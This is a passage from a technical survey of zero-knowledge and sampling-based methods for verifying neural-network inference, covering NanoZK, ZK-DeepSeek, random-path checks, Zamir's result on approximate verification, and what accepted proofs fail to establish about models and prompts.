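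c_l = H(c_(l−1), B_l, l)

Each digest depends on all the commitments before it and on their order.

The prover then generates a Halo2 proof π_l for each layer, with c_W, B_(l−1), B_l and the layer number as public values. The circuit checks that the private input opens B_(l−1), that the private output opens B_l, that the weights belong to c_W, and that the layer's computation turns the input into the output. Halo2 uses the inner product argument here, a commitment scheme that needs no setup with a trapdoor.

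The verifier receives the proofs, the commitments, the digests and y, and checks that

- c_W is the value that the model holder announced for this model;
- every c_l equals the hash of the previous digest, the received B_l and l;
- every π_l is valid for the B_(l−1) and B_l in the same list;
- the ends match, with x as a public input to the embedding proof and B_(L+1) as a commitment to y. The model holder reveals r_(L+1) so that the verifier can recompute this commitment.

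### Why hashing the activation isn't enough

The main text of the paper also gives a simpler description, in which c_l is the hash of h_l. The provider's machine computes this hash outside the circuit and passes it in as a public input, which, taken literally, would not bind c_l to the h_l used in the circuit.

In the toy network, the cheater could hash (3, 1) to get c_1 and attach c_1 to both proofs. The circuit for layer 1 works on (3, 1) and the circuit for layer 2 works on (7, 0). Neither circuit computes SHA-256, so no equation connects its private activation to c_1. The hashes attached to the two proofs match, both proofs are valid, and the output is 7. The verifier can't recompute the hash without the secret activation.

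One remedy is to compute the hash inside the circuit. Wang estimates that this takes about 25,000 constraints per 64-byte SHA-256 block. For GPT-2 Small with 128 tokens, an activation stored at two bytes per number fills 3,072 blocks, so hashing it would take about 77 million constraints. Each layer would have to hash two activations.

The version in Wang's appendix, which the formal proof relies on, uses B_l instead. The circuit for layer 2 then accepts (7, 0) only if the cheater can open B_1 to it, which the binding property rules out. Checking the opening could also take a lot of computation, since it involves one elliptic-curve multiplication per entry of the activation. Wang argues that the prover already does this work. This is plausible because Halo2 with the inner product argument commits to each column of its grid in the same form, so an activation with its own column could need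 little extra work.

So the verifier recomputes the hash from the public bytes of B_l, never from an activation. The chain adds very little for a verifier that checks every layer, because the proofs for layers 1 and 2 must both be valid for the same B_1 in the list, and that alone makes the layers consistent. A cheater who found two lists with the same digest would still need valid proofs for the list they sent.

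The chain also ties each proof to one run, because the Fiat-Shamir challenges for π_l depend on c_(l−1) and c_l. Its last digest fixes the whole list of commitments in 32 bytes, which helps if an auditor wants to pick a few layers to check only after the model holder has committed to all of them.

### The first layer that goes wrong

Wang's soundness argument compares a forged run with the honest one. Suppose the verifier accepts an output y that the committed model doesn't produce for the input x. Both runs start by embedding the customer's own x, but they end with different outputs, so some layer must be the first whose output differs between them.

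The layer before the wrong one still produced the correct output. If the wrong layer used that output as its input, its proof is of a false statement, because the committed weights determine the honest output. If it used a different input, the commitment at the boundary has two different openings. The cheat with (7, 0) is the second case. Layer 1 outputs (3, 1), layer 2 correctly computes 7 from (7, 0), and B_1 would have to open to both (3, 1) and (7, 0).

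The theorem allows a probability of 2^−128 each for a false layer proof, a commitment with two openings and a hash collision. With the embedding and the output head there are L + 2 places where these can happen, so

ε ≤ 3(L + 2)·2^−128

For 32 layers this is 102·2^−128, or about 3 × 10^−37. The bound grows in proportion to the number of layers, so depth isn't a problem. But the 2^−128 figure is based on an assumed limit on how much work a cheater can do. A cheater who computes 2^64 hashes has about a 2^−129 chance of finding a SHA-256 collision, but one who could compute 2^128 hashes would probably succeed.

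The formal protocol has one circuit per block, but the total of 83 kilobytes that Wang reports for 12 layers is for separate attention and MLP proofs of about 3.5 kilobytes each. This split creates another boundary inside each block, and the activation there needs its own commitment, which the formal list from B_0 to B_(L+1) doesn't include. Adding these commitments would barely change the bound, but without them the provider could substitute a different activation at that boundary.

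### What Wang measured

The measurements come from one Intel Xeon processor with 64 gigabytes of memory and no graphics card. Width is the number of values per token, which is 768 in GPT-2 Small.

| Width | Proving attention | Verifying attention | Proving a full block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.9 s | 0.013 s | 6.1 s |
| 32 | 5.1 s | 0.095 s | 12.3 s |
| 64 | 22.0 s | 0.365 s | 39.5 s |
| 128 | 92.9 s | 1.747 s | 94.2 s |
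| 256 | 184.3 s | 3.396 s | out of memory |

These times exclude a one-time setup for each circuit, which took 17 minutes for attention at width 256. At that width, even one block per proof needed more than 64 gigabytes of memory, too much for this machine. The circuits still did better than ezkl on the same processor. Ezkl took 19.5 seconds for attention at width 16 and ran out of memory at anything wider.

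Verification takes longer than Wang's abstract suggests, because the figure of 22 milliseconds "at any width" applies only to the MLP. The attention circuit grows 256-fold, from 2^14 rows at width 16 to 2^22 at width 256, and verification takes 261 times as long. Verification time is therefore nearly proportional to circuit size, although Wang describes the verifier's work as logarithmic. If this trend holds, verifying an attention proof with the 2^24 rows planned for GPT-2's width would take about 14 seconds, or nearly three minutes for 12 layers, compared with Wang's figure of about three seconds for ordinary GPT-2 inference.

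An appendix gives measurements from a faster machine, where verifying attention takes 22 to 25 milliseconds at every width up to 256. Wang warns against comparing the two sets and treats the Xeon figures as authoritative. The faster machine has about twice the Xeon's single-thread speed, which can't explain the 135-fold gap between the two sets at width 256.

The MLP results are also hard to interpret. Proving took about 6.3 seconds at every width from 64 to 768, because the circuit always has 2^17 rows. At width 768 an MLP has about 4.7 million weights and needs at least one multiplication per weight for each token, so every row would have to hold about 36 multiplications. In a separate series of MLP circuits, Wang lists 2,117,632 constraints at width 512, which is exactly one for each of the 2,097,152 weights plus ten for each of the 2,048 hidden neurons. The same formula fits the other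 five widths. These constraints cover the arithmetic for a single token, with none left to check the weights against c_W. At least in that series, the times seem to omit the step that ties the proof to a particular model, which roughly doubled the proving time in Kang and colleagues' system.

Running the proofs in parallel, with one worker per proof on the same processor, was only 2.66 times faster, less than the design should allow, because the workers competed for the processor's shared cache.

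### What Wang only projected

NanoZK has not proved a block at GPT-2's width. Wang projects that a graphics card would take 25 seconds to prove attention and 68 seconds to prove a full block. Twelve blocks would then take about 14 minutes in sequence, or two minutes on 12 cards. Wang starts from the measured times, assumes that they grow with the square of the width, and divides the time for the slowest cryptographic step by 15 to 30.

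Width 768 is three times 256, so attention would take nine times 184.3 seconds, or about 28 minutes, on the processor. Dividing that by 30 gives 55 seconds, more than double the projected 25. In Wang's own test of the cryptographic step, an RTX 3090 card was at best about twice as fast as a 32-thread processor, far less than the assumed factor of 30. Wang calls the projection an order-of-magnitude estimate and does not claim a GPT-2-scale result.

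### ZK-DeepSeek: proofs about proofs

Checking a proof is a computation, so a circuit can do it, and the result is a proof that another proof was valid. Chabanne and colleagues did this once, to check proofs of matrix products. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Yunxiao Wang, 2025) does so at every level. The system splits DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion weights, into layers, the layers into components such as a softmax or a matrix product, and the components into rows and short segments. It proves the segments separately and merges the proofs step by step into one proof for the whole model.

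Recursion is difficult to repeat many times because a verifier computes with points on an elliptic curve, and the coordinates of those points usually belong to a different finite field from the circuit's numbers. ZK-DeepSeek uses Pickles, the recursion system of the Mina blockchain, which alternates between two curves so that each curve's circuits can efficiently check proofs made on the other.

A merged proof guarantees that the layers are consistent only if the outer circuit checks that one layer's output is the next layer's input. In the toy network, each inner proof has public values that identify its input, output and weights. The outer circuit takes both proofs as private data and runs the verifier on each. This alone would not stop the cheater with (7, 0), who has two valid proofs. The outer circuit therefore also contains a copy constraint, which forces the output value of the proof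 for layer 1 to equal the input value of the proof for layer 2. The outer proof's public values describe only x, y and the weights. The boundary value is part of its witness, so the customer neither sees it nor has to compare anything.

An extractor works from the outside in. From the outer proof it obtains the two inner proofs, and from those the activations.

ZK-DeepSeek identifies an activation by a fingerprint, as the sum-check systems do. It multiplies the entries by successive powers of a random number z and adds the results. With z = 10, the honest activation (3, 1) has the fingerprint 3 + 10 = 13, while (7, 0) has the fingerprint 7, so the copy constraint fails. A component with two inputs, such as the addition in a residual connection, has a fingerprint for each input, and each must match the fingerprint at that input's source.

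The same fingerprint makes it quicker to prove a matrix product. In the first layer of the toy network, the rows of W_1 have fingerprints 1 + 10 = 11 and 1 − 10 = −9. Multiplying these by the entries of x = (2, 1) and adding the results gives 22 − 9 = 13, the fingerprint of the correct output. For a 24 × 7,168 activation and a 7,168 × 512 weight matrix, this reduces about 88 million multiplications to roughly 3.8 million constraints.

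The link between layers is sound only if the model holder must fix every activation before it learns z. If it knows beforehand that z will be 10, it can give the second layer (13, 0), which also has the fingerprint 13, and announce 13 as the output. Yunxiao Wang specifies that z is random, but not when the model holder learns it. Wang also proposes reusing the proof for a weight matrix in later multiplications. The values 11 and −9 depend on z, so such a proof can be reused only while z stays the same. The model holder would then know z before computing a later query's activations, and the link would no longer be sound.

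In DeepSeek-V3, a gating step scores 256 groups of weights, called experts, for each token, and only eight of them run. The proof must also show that these eight follow from the activation, or the provider could send a token through other experts whose weights are equally genuine. To show this, the circuit proves that a list of scores is correctly sorted and takes the top entries. It checks that the product of all (z − a_i) is the same for the original and sorted lists, since order doesn't affect the product: (3, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 3) give the same result. It then checks that the sorted list is in the right order.

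### What ran, and how long it took

Yunxiao Wang converted the whole model to whole-number arithmetic, which increased its size from 680 gigabytes to 2.5 terabytes. The proving tests covered eight separate components with 24 rows of data each, on a workstation with 64 gigabytes of memory. The proofs ran on the processor. These are some of the results:

| Component | Proving time |
|---|---|
| Choice of experts | 41 minutes |
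| Embedding | 80 minutes |
| Rotary position encoding | 5.4 hours |
| Softmax | 11.0 hours |
| One matrix product in attention | 56.7 hours |

The paper reports no proof for a complete layer or for the whole model. Every timed merge was within a single component, so the measurements don't cover the copy constraints that the design includes between components.

About 95% of the time for the matrix product went into 64 proofs about its 3.7 million weights. At the same rate, such proofs for all 671 billion weights would take this workstation more than a thousand years. Yunxiao Wang expects a version for graphics cards to be several orders of magnitude faster, but hasn't measured one.

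The tests support the claim of constant proof size. A proof for one segment and a proof for an entire component are each 32 to 36 kilobytes and take about a third of a second to check, even when the component's proof combines 3,072 smaller ones.

### Chain or recursion

With a chain, the customer receives a proof for every layer. At the 6.9 kilobytes per block that Zhaohui Wang projects for GPT-2's width, a model with 80 blocks would need about 550 kilobytes, compared with 36 kilobytes or less with recursion. Both are easy to download, so verification time is a better reason than size to choose recursion. NanoZK's verifier would take about 21 seconds to check twelve attention proofs at width 128 one after another, though it could check them in parallel. A recursive proof for a whole model should take no longer to check than one for a segment.

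The prover does the extra work instead. In ZK-DeepSeek, merging takes about 60% of the time for the embedding, the rotary encoding and one of the normalisation steps. This share is calculated by subtraction, because the time reported for each level includes the levels below it. Merging also limits parallel proving. The proofs in a chain are independent once the commitments exist, but a binary tree over 64 proofs needs six rounds of merging, and each round has to wait for the one before.

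The folding that Chen and colleagues use in ZKTorch lies between the two. It needs no verifier inside a circuit, but the customer's verifier has to check the folding, so the verifier's work still grows with the size of the model.

A provider could also combine a chain with recursion. NanoZK's commitments are points on one of the two curves that Pickles uses. In principle, an outer circuit could check all the layer proofs and require neighbouring ones to have the same B_l, and the customer would receive a single short proof. The provider could still generate the layer proofs in parallel, and only the merging would have to wait for them.

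## 2025 and 2026: checking only some layers, or allowing small errors

Proving every layer of a large model takes a long time, even when many machines share the work. The prover can do less by proving only a few layers, which the verifier picks at random, but a cheater will sometimes escape detection. The verifier can also reduce the work by accepting slightly wrong layer outputs, so that the network can run in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. A cheater may then pass every check and still announce a badly wrong output.

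### Commit first, then choose

With sampling, the prover first commits to every activation, as in a full layer-by-layer proof. The verifier then picks a few layers, and the prover proves only those.

The commitments fix a single activation at each boundary, so a splice such as (7, 0) produces one false layer, and the cheater escapes only if the verifier doesn't check that layer. The commitments have to come before the verifier chooses which layers to check, because a cheater who knew the choice in advance would put the false layer where it wouldn't be checked.

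If one of 32 boundaries is inconsistent and the verifier opens four at random, the chance of catching the provider is 4/32, or 12.5%. If the provider cheats this way on 20 queries and the verifier draws afresh each time, the chance of escaping every check is 0.875^20, or about 7%. But an insurer that wants to falsify one particular denial needs to cheat only once, and has an 87.5% chance of escaping.

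These checks are more likely to catch a provider when more of the run is wrong. A provider that skips 16 of the 32 layers to save money fails about 95% of them, and one that runs a different model throughout has the wrong weights in every layer. To limit the inconsistency to a single boundary between layers, a provider usually has to run the genuine model everywhere else, which saves no computation. However, a provider that has stored the activations from an earlier query can run the first layer on the new input, splice in the rest of the old run, and return the old answer with almost no computation.

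Fines can make up for a low chance of detection. If cheating is caught 12.5% of the time, the cheater keeps its gain in seven cases out of eight, so a fine of more than seven times the gain makes cheating unprofitable on average.

The verifier's choice of layers also has to be unpredictable. Wang suggests computing it from a hash of the published commitments, as in the Fiat-Shamir transformation. This works badly here because a cheater can retry with new blinding numbers until the chosen layers miss the false one. With a detection rate of 12.5%, the cheater's first attempt succeeds seven times out of eight. Even at a rate of 99.9%, the cheater would need only about a thousand attempts, which a computer can make in well under a minute if it changes one commitment at a time. The verifier should therefore draw the layers itself or use a public source of randomness that produces its value after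 the commitments are published.

### Spreading the checks over many answers

Sampling suits a verifier who cares about a whole batch of answers. *PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a marketplace for training data, where a model owner wants to know how useful a dataset is before paying for it. The model owner and the data owner compute a score from the model's answers on a small selection of the data. The first part of the network runs inside a secure two-party computation, then the data owner runs the middle part and the model owner runs the last part, so each has to convince the other that it computed honestly.

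Their protocol is a form of cut-and-choose, in which one side commits to many pieces of work and the other picks some to inspect. The prover uses Merkle trees to commit to the weights, the inputs and all intermediate activations. The verifier then picks some data points and layers. For each pick, the prover gives a zero-knowledge proof that applying the layer's committed weights to its committed input produces its committed output.

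Suppose the verifier audits m of N data points and s of L layers for each audited point. If k of the audited points are false, each in one layer, the chance of missing all of them is

((L − s)/L)^k

and averaging over the possible values of k gives the chance that the cheater escapes. Wong and colleagues' example has 100 points, ten layers and ten falsified points, and the verifier audits 25 points with six layers each. They put the chance of detection at over 80%, and the formula gives about 81%. The verifier checks only 150 of the 1,000 layer evaluations.

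If only one point is falsified, the same audit catches it only by picking both that point and the falsified layer, which has a probability of 25/100 × 6/10, or 15%. Wong and colleagues accept this because one altered answer hardly changes a dataset's score, but a customer with one insurance claim would have less reason to accept it.

Wong and colleagues ran their experiments on small image networks with 50 data points. The verifier sampled 30 of the points and between a third and a half of the layers. Proving and checking the middle part took 2 to 15 seconds, not counting setup. The last part took under ten seconds for the two smaller networks but 13 minutes for the largest, which had 1.7 million weights. Wong and colleagues say they require over 85% detection when a cheater alters 15% of the points. The setting that samples one layer in three falls slightly short, because their formula gives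 about 84% detection when a cheater alters eight of the 50 points.

### Choosing the layers that matter most

An auditor with a small budget may prefer to pick layers deliberately, and NanoZK has a partial mode for this. The provider still publishes all the commitments and the hash chain, but the auditor checks only the proofs for the chosen layers. The guarantee for those layers is as strong as before, but it doesn't cover the rest.

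Wang ranks the layers by Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's predictions react to small changes in its weights. The score of layer l is

I_l = tr(F_l)/|θ_l|

where tr(F_l) adds up this sensitivity over the layer's weights and |θ_l| is the number of weights. The auditor checks the layers with the highest scores. On GPT-2, the scores correlated closely with the effect of adding random noise (a rank correlation of about 0.9).

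With a budget of half the layers, this choice covered 64.7% of GPT-2's total sensitivity, compared with 54.3% for a random choice. For TinyLLaMA, a language model with 1.1 billion weights, the shares were 86.0% and 79.3%. A random half of the layers covers half of the total on average, so both random figures are higher than expected. The 79.3% probably comes from one or a few lucky draws, in which case Wang understates the ranking's advantage.

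A cheater who splices in a whole activation can do so at the least sensitive layer and still get the output they want, so covering more of the sensitivity doesn't mean catching more cheaters. The provider also has the weights, so it can compute the same ranking and know which layers a Fisher-guided auditor will skip. Checking half the layers would catch a single false layer half the time if the choice were random, but would never catch a cheater who had predicted the choice. Wang's partial mode therefore requires either that the auditor keep the selection strategy hidden or that everyone accept detection by chance. Wang presents the ranking as a way to save effort and makes no security claim for it. Keeping the ranking hidden would be awkward in practice, because somebody with access to the weights has to compute the scores, and NanoZK hides the weights from the auditor.

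DSperse, a framework from 2025, also proves only selected parts of a network, called slices. Audits, repeated runs or financial incentives have to keep the rest consistent. If a proof covers a slice but not the part of the network before it, the prover can still feed that slice an activation that the earlier part never produced.

### One random path from output to input

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes sampling down to single neurons and does without proofs of whole layers. The prover commits to the execution trace, the list of all activations, with a Merkle tree. A similar commitment to the weights is already public. The protocol then runs as follows:

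- The verifier sends a random challenge, which selects one neuron in the output layer.
- The prover opens that neuron's activation, the activations of all its parents, and the weights that connect them.
- The verifier recomputes the neuron from its parents and compares the result with the opened value.
- The challenge selects one parent at random, and the check repeats for that neuron, down to the input.

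The verifier does a small amount of ordinary arithmetic and never runs the whole model, unlike the checker in activation-fingerprint schemes such as TOPLOC.

The team first considered checking isolated neurons. But in its experiments, substitute models differed from the genuine one mainly in the later layers, so a random check in an early layer would often pass. A path crosses every layer and ends at the customer's input, which the cheater can't change.

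In the toy network, the cheater commits to (2, 1), then (7, 0), then 7. The check at the output passes, since 7 − 0 = 7. The challenge then selects one of the two hidden neurons. Either choice exposes the cheat, because the cheater claimed 7 for the first neuron, which should be 3, and 0 for the second, which should be 1. A path is therefore very likely to catch the splice of a whole activation, because it has to cross the spliced boundary, where almost every entry is wrong.

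A forger is harder to catch when they change as few neurons as possible. With the hidden activation (9, 1), the output is 9 − 2 = 7, and only the first hidden neuron is false. The path now finds the error half the time. In a layer with N neurons, this chance falls to 1/N, and the team acknowledges that no single-path method can guarantee more. Llama-2-7B's activations are 4,096 numbers wide, so one path would catch such a forgery about 0.02% of the time. A 50% chance of catching it would require about 2,800 independent paths.

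A forger can leave the hidden activations of a language model alone and raise the score of one token in the output layer. Llama-2 chooses among 32,000 tokens, so a path would start at the altered score only once in 32,000 queries.

### What the team proved and what it measured

The main guarantee, called other-model soundness, covers a provider that runs a different model and commits honestly to that model's trace. The proof rests on two conditions. The first is trace separation: if two models give sufficiently different outputs for a query, their traces must also be far apart, except with probability ε_sep. The second is a good test, which accepts a trace that is far from the honest one with probability at most ε_tst. Under these conditions, the team proves that a substitute model with a clearly different output passes with probability at most

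ε_sep + ε_tst

and that replacing direct access to the trace with Merkle commitments adds only a negligible amount.

The team doesn't prove either condition for real networks and says that formal guarantees of trace separation are still missing. The second condition also has a gap, because its formal definition of a good test covers every trace that is far from the honest one, including forged traces. A single path can't satisfy this definition for a trace with one false neuron, since every value computed from that neuron also changes, which puts the trace far from the honest one. The theorem still holds if the definition covers only honest traces of other models, which is the case the main experiments address.

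The first experiment used two copies of ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million weights, one trained to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. On 3,522 pictures of dogs, with 50 random paths per picture, the two networks' internal values differed on every path. The smallest average difference along a path was 0.070. The first layers hardly differed, presumably because both networks had learned similar basic features.

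The second experiment compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, whose weights differ by only about 5%. Across 25 sequences, the average difference grew from 0.013 in the first block to 0.267 in the last. The test is realistic because a provider might well serve a fine-tuned copy in place of the advertised model.

These numbers are "separation values". For each layer of the genuine model, the team compared the output computed from the honest activations with the output computed from the other model's activations. The verifier can't make this comparison because it doesn't have the honest activations. Instead, it checks whether a neuron's claimed output follows from its claimed inputs.

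The toy forgery with (9, 1) shows that a layer's separation value doesn't indicate whether the verifier's check can catch the forgery there. At the second layer, the honest input gives 1 and the forged input gives 7, so the separation value is 6, yet the check passes. At the first layer, both computations start from the customer's x, so the separation value is 0, yet this is the layer where the check can fail.

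The difference probably doesn't matter much for an honest trace of a substitute model. The substitute's weights differ from the committed ones almost everywhere, so most neurons should fail an exact check. The difference matters more for the team's experiments with forged traces. In one, the team used gradient descent, the usual method for training a network, to search for activations in Llama-2-7B that would lead to a chosen output. Over about 3.5 million path evaluations, the separation value never fell below 0.373, and the team concluded that the attack had failed. In another, the team swapped the most and least likely tokens and adjusted the activations to match, and the smallest separation value was 0.031.

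But a trace with a wrong output must differ from the honest trace somewhere, so a large separation value doesn't show that a forgery would fail. The useful number would be the share of neurons at which the forged trace breaks the network's equations. The team warns that stronger attacks may exist, and leaves security against arbitrary forgeries as an open problem for language models.

### Milliseconds instead of minutes

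The team compared its protocol with zkLLM, which produces cryptographic proofs for a language model's entire computation. The team ran both on Llama-2-7B, using a computer with an RTX 3090 graphics card, but took zkLLM's proof size from the zkLLM paper.

| | Random path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment or proving time | 5.8 milliseconds | 388.3 seconds |
| Proof size | 3.4 MB | 183 KB |
| Verification time | 12.44 milliseconds | 2.36 seconds |

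Opening an entry of the Merkle tree adds about 0.007 milliseconds. The prover is fast because it only hashes numbers the model computes anyway, in 192 arrays of 64 × 4,096 values each.

However, the two systems offer different guarantees, and closing part of that gap would remove much of the advantage. A 50% chance of finding one false neuron requires 2,800 paths, which would take up to 9.5 gigabytes, compared with about 14 gigabytes for the entire model at two bytes per weight.

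The random path also reveals activations and weights. Each proof contains one row of 4,096 activations from each of the 192 arrays, nearly 800,000 in total, and about as many weights. After roughly 9,000 proofs, the provider would have sent out as many weights as the model contains, though many would be repeats. The team suggests proving the values on the path in zero knowledge, which should still take less time than proving the whole network, but it hasn't built this.

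A second protocol in the same paper avoids the low odds of detection by using two servers, at least one of which must be honest. If their outputs differ, a binary search through their traces finds the step where the traces diverge, and the verifier checks only that step. For 32 boundaries, the search takes five comparisons. The protocol works only if two honest servers would produce identical traces, and with floating-point numbers they may not.

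### Small errors that pass every check

Floating-point numbers have a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Different graphics cards may add numbers in different orders, so an honest prover and an honest verifier can disagree slightly. A verifier who insists on exact equality would reject honest work, and so may be tempted to accept any layer that is correct to within some small δ.

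Zamir (2026), in *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference*, shows that such checks don't guarantee a nearly correct output. The prover supplies the activations ŷ_0, ŷ_1, …, ŷ_k. The first must equal x, and for every later layer the verifier requires

|ŷ_i − f_i(ŷ_(i−1))| ≤ δ

in every entry. The check compares each activation with the one the prover supplied just before it, errors included. Nothing in it refers to the honest run, so the errors can build up.

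Suppose every layer doubles the errors it receives and the prover adds the full δ each time. The total error e_l after layer l is then

e_l = 2·e_(l−1) + δ

With δ = 0.01, the error is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and 0.07 after three. After 12 layers it is 0.01 × (2^12 − 1) = 40.95, although each layer's own computation is within 0.01 of correct. Half of the total comes from the first layer's error, which the other 11 layers multiply by 2,048. Doubling is not unusual. For example, if both inputs to the toy network are too high by 0.01, the first hidden neuron is off by 0.02.

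Even if ordinary trained networks don't amplify errors like this, Zamir shows that the model holder can build the weakness in. For any network with ReLU layers, there is another that gives exactly the same output for every input when computed exactly, but lets the prover steer the output almost at will. The construction adds extra neurons to each hidden layer. In an exact run they are always zero and have no effect, but each layer multiplies them by a number g, and the last layer adds them to the output with a weight M.

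For example, suppose a 12-layer network with g = 2 and M = 1 has an honest output of 1. The cheater reports 0.00586 instead of 0 for one extra neuron in the first layer, which is within the tolerance of 0.01, and computes everything else exactly. The next ten layers each double this value, bringing it to 6, and the last layer adds it to the output, which becomes 7.

If all outputs lie between −R and R, the prover can reach any value in that range when

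M = 2R/(δ·g^(k−2))

for a network with k layers. Zamir gives an example with R = 20, δ = 0.001, g = 2 and 20 layers, where M is only about 0.15. No unusually large weight would give the trick away.

Benchmark tests can't find the weakness because the altered network gives the same answers as the original. The model holder can let an auditor test the altered network, commit to its weights and use the weakness later. An auditor who could read the weights might notice neurons that never do anything, at least in this undisguised version.

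Sampling doesn't help against this attack either. Every layer passes the verifier's test, so even a verifier who opened them all would accept. The attack affects the random-path protocol if it runs on floating-point numbers, since overly strict thresholds may, as the team notes, reject honest provers.

### How to get a bound back

Zamir doesn't claim that approximate verification is impossible. A bound on the final error needs either an assumption about the network's stability or an analysis of how errors propagate through the particular protocol.

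Stability means that no layer enlarges an error by more than some factor κ. If κ isn't 1, the total error after L layers is then at most

δ·(κ^L − 1)/(κ − 1)

For trained GPT-2 Small, Wang measured a factor of about 1.05 per block. With δ = 0.01 and 12 layers, this gives 0.16 instead of 40.95. With 80 layers, the same δ and factor would give 9.7.

A measured factor isn't enough against a model holder who designed the network. In Zamir's construction, the extra neurons stay at zero in every honest run, so measurements on ordinary inputs could miss the doubling. Somebody would have to derive the bound from the committed weights and show that it holds for every error the verifier's tolerance permits.

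NanoZK doesn't have this problem, even though it approximates functions such as softmax and GELU with lookup tables. The tables are fixed and the circuit checks its own arithmetic exactly, so each input allows only one set of activations and the prover can't choose an error. Wang uses the stability factor to estimate the accuracy of this fixed approximation, meaning how far it strays from the original model.

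The other remedy is to build the tolerance into the proof system. Bitan, DeStefano, Goldwasser, Ishai, Kalai and Thaler did this for sum-check in 2025, and Zamir says the objection doesn't apply to their work. In their protocol, the two sides exchange approximate real or complex numbers, and the verifier compares them up to a tolerance in each round. The security proof uses the polynomials' low degree to control how the relaxed checks affect one another from round to round. According to Zamir, soundness weakens at a reasonable rate as the tolerance grows.

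## 2024 to 2026: what an accepted proof does not establish

Even a proof that covers every layer, links every boundary and allows no error establishes only one particular statement. The public part of that statement consists of the network's architecture, a commitment C to the weights, the input x and the output y. The proof shows that the model holder knows weights W, a blinding number ρ and activations h_0 to h_L with

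C = Commit(W; ρ)

h_0 = x and h_L = y

h_l = f_l(h_(l−1); W_l) for every layer l from 1 to L

An accepted proof establishes layer consistency, meaning that the h_(l−1) entering one layer is the same h_(l−1) that left the layer before. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li) calls this guarantee "commitment-relative" because it ties the output to whatever weights the provider committed to, not to any outside reference. If the provider commits to the wrong weights from the start, the customer gets a valid proof of the wrong model's answer.

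### The right model and the full prompt

Something outside the proof has to connect C with the model the customer has in mind. An auditor who has examined the model can publish or sign C. Luck and colleagues describe this arrangement for their insurance company, where each later proof shows that the decision came from the model whose commitment the auditor approved. The customer's software then has to compare the C in every proof with the auditor's copy. If the weights are public, anyone can compute C, as long as the provider reveals the blinding number or doesn't use one.

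If there is no audit and the weights are secret, the customer has no trusted value to compare with C. The customer can still check that C stays the same from week to week and that other customers see the same value. This rules out an unannounced change of model, but the provider may have committed to the wrong model at the start. Gong and colleagues also show that a proof about committed weights doesn't establish that a model of the declared size did the computation.

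An accepted proof also does not establish that the network received the customer's whole prompt. The x in the statement is the sequence of tokens that entered the network, which is rarely just what the customer typed. A chat service usually puts its own instructions in front of the prompt, adds the earlier conversation and drops the oldest part when the text gets too long. The proof does not cover these steps because they happen before h_0, so a provider can cut off half the prompt and still give a valid proof for the rest.

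To close this gap, the customer's software can rebuild x from the text, using a published template and tokenizer. If the provider wants to keep its instructions secret, it can commit to them and prove that x consists of the committed instructions followed by the customer's text. The customer then knows that the instructions haven't changed, but not what they are. In the insurance example, the claimant could sign a commitment to the complete claim file, and the proof would have to refer to that commitment so that the company couldn't leave out a document.

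Language models often choose each token partly at random, so the random seed is also an input. Gong and colleagues assume that the seed is public and committed. Otherwise, a provider could generate a hundred answers with different seeds and prove only the one it prefers. The customer could prevent this by choosing the seed, or by making the provider commit to one before it sees the prompt.

The statement also does not cover whether the model is any good. A network that denies every insurance claim satisfies its own layer equations as well as any other network. Evidence of quality has to come from tests. A model holder can prove a test score for the weights behind C, but the score's usefulness as evidence depends on how the test data were chosen.

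### Tests on data that the model holder has seen

Luck and colleagues studied this problem in July 2026. A typical certificate proves that the committed model h passes a test f on one audit dataset, written f(h, S_audit) = 1. For example, f might require that at most 5% of the answers are wrong. The auditor, however, wants to know whether h would pass on new data from the same source. Cryptographic soundness doesn't guarantee this, because it applies to a fixed statement that includes S_audit.

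The missing assumption is that the model is independent of the test data. If the model holder sees the data before committing to a model, it can produce one that does well on those data and badly elsewhere. In one of Luck and colleagues' experiments, a model reached over 99% accuracy on the audit data but less than 30% on fresh samples. In another, models treated men and women almost equally on the audit data, but the gap in treatment on new data was close to the largest possible. Standard statistical tests on the training data didn't reliably detect the problem. The main experiments used decision trees and tables of data on subjects such as employment, credit and crime. Luck and colleagues describe their evidence for neural networks as preliminary.

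They reviewed nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six lack a safeguard outright:

- Confidential-PROFITT certifies that decision trees are fair, but assumes that the model holder commits to its training data honestly.
- Confidential-DPproof certifies that training protected the privacy of people in the data, but the model holder chooses the data.
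- P2NIA lets the model holder supply the test data and the answers, with no proof that the answers came from the model.

The other three are zkCNN, ezDPS (a scheme for older types of classifiers) and a scheme for decision trees. Their papers don't specify the audit in enough detail to settle the matter, but they mention public datasets, which a model holder can study in advance.

Luck and colleagues distinguish between zkCNN's two uses, proving a single prediction and proving a model's accuracy. Soundness for a single prediction is clearly defined. A prover shouldn't be able to produce a commitment, an input, a prediction and an accepted proof if the committed model gives a different prediction for that input. This definition covers layer consistency, because the model's weights and the input determine the correct prediction. With a suitable commitment scheme, zkCNN also has knowledge soundness,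 so an extractor can recover the weights. But the zkCNN paper doesn't define security for its proof of accuracy, so it isn't fully clear what that proof guarantees.

The three schemes that resist the problem do so in different ways. In Kang and colleagues' protocol, the provider commits to the model before the customer reveals the test set. FairProof gives each customer a separate certificate and needs no test set. OATH can fall back on checks of customers' real queries. Even these schemes give no formal guarantee about data they have not checked. Luck and colleagues stress that none of the earlier work is technically incorrect, but they object that its guarantees may not be the ones an auditor needs.

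The repair is a fixed order of events, which they call commit-sample-prove. The provider commits to the model, the auditor then draws fresh test data, and the provider proves the score. Suppose the auditor wants a true error rate of at most t and passes any model whose error rate on n samples is at most t + δ. Then a model that passes has a true error rate of at most t + 2δ, except with probability

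2·e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 samples and δ = 0.02, this probability is about 0.07%. If t is 5%, the auditor accepts up to 700 wrong answers and can conclude that the true error rate is at most 9%. Halving δ to 0.01 requires 40,000 samples.

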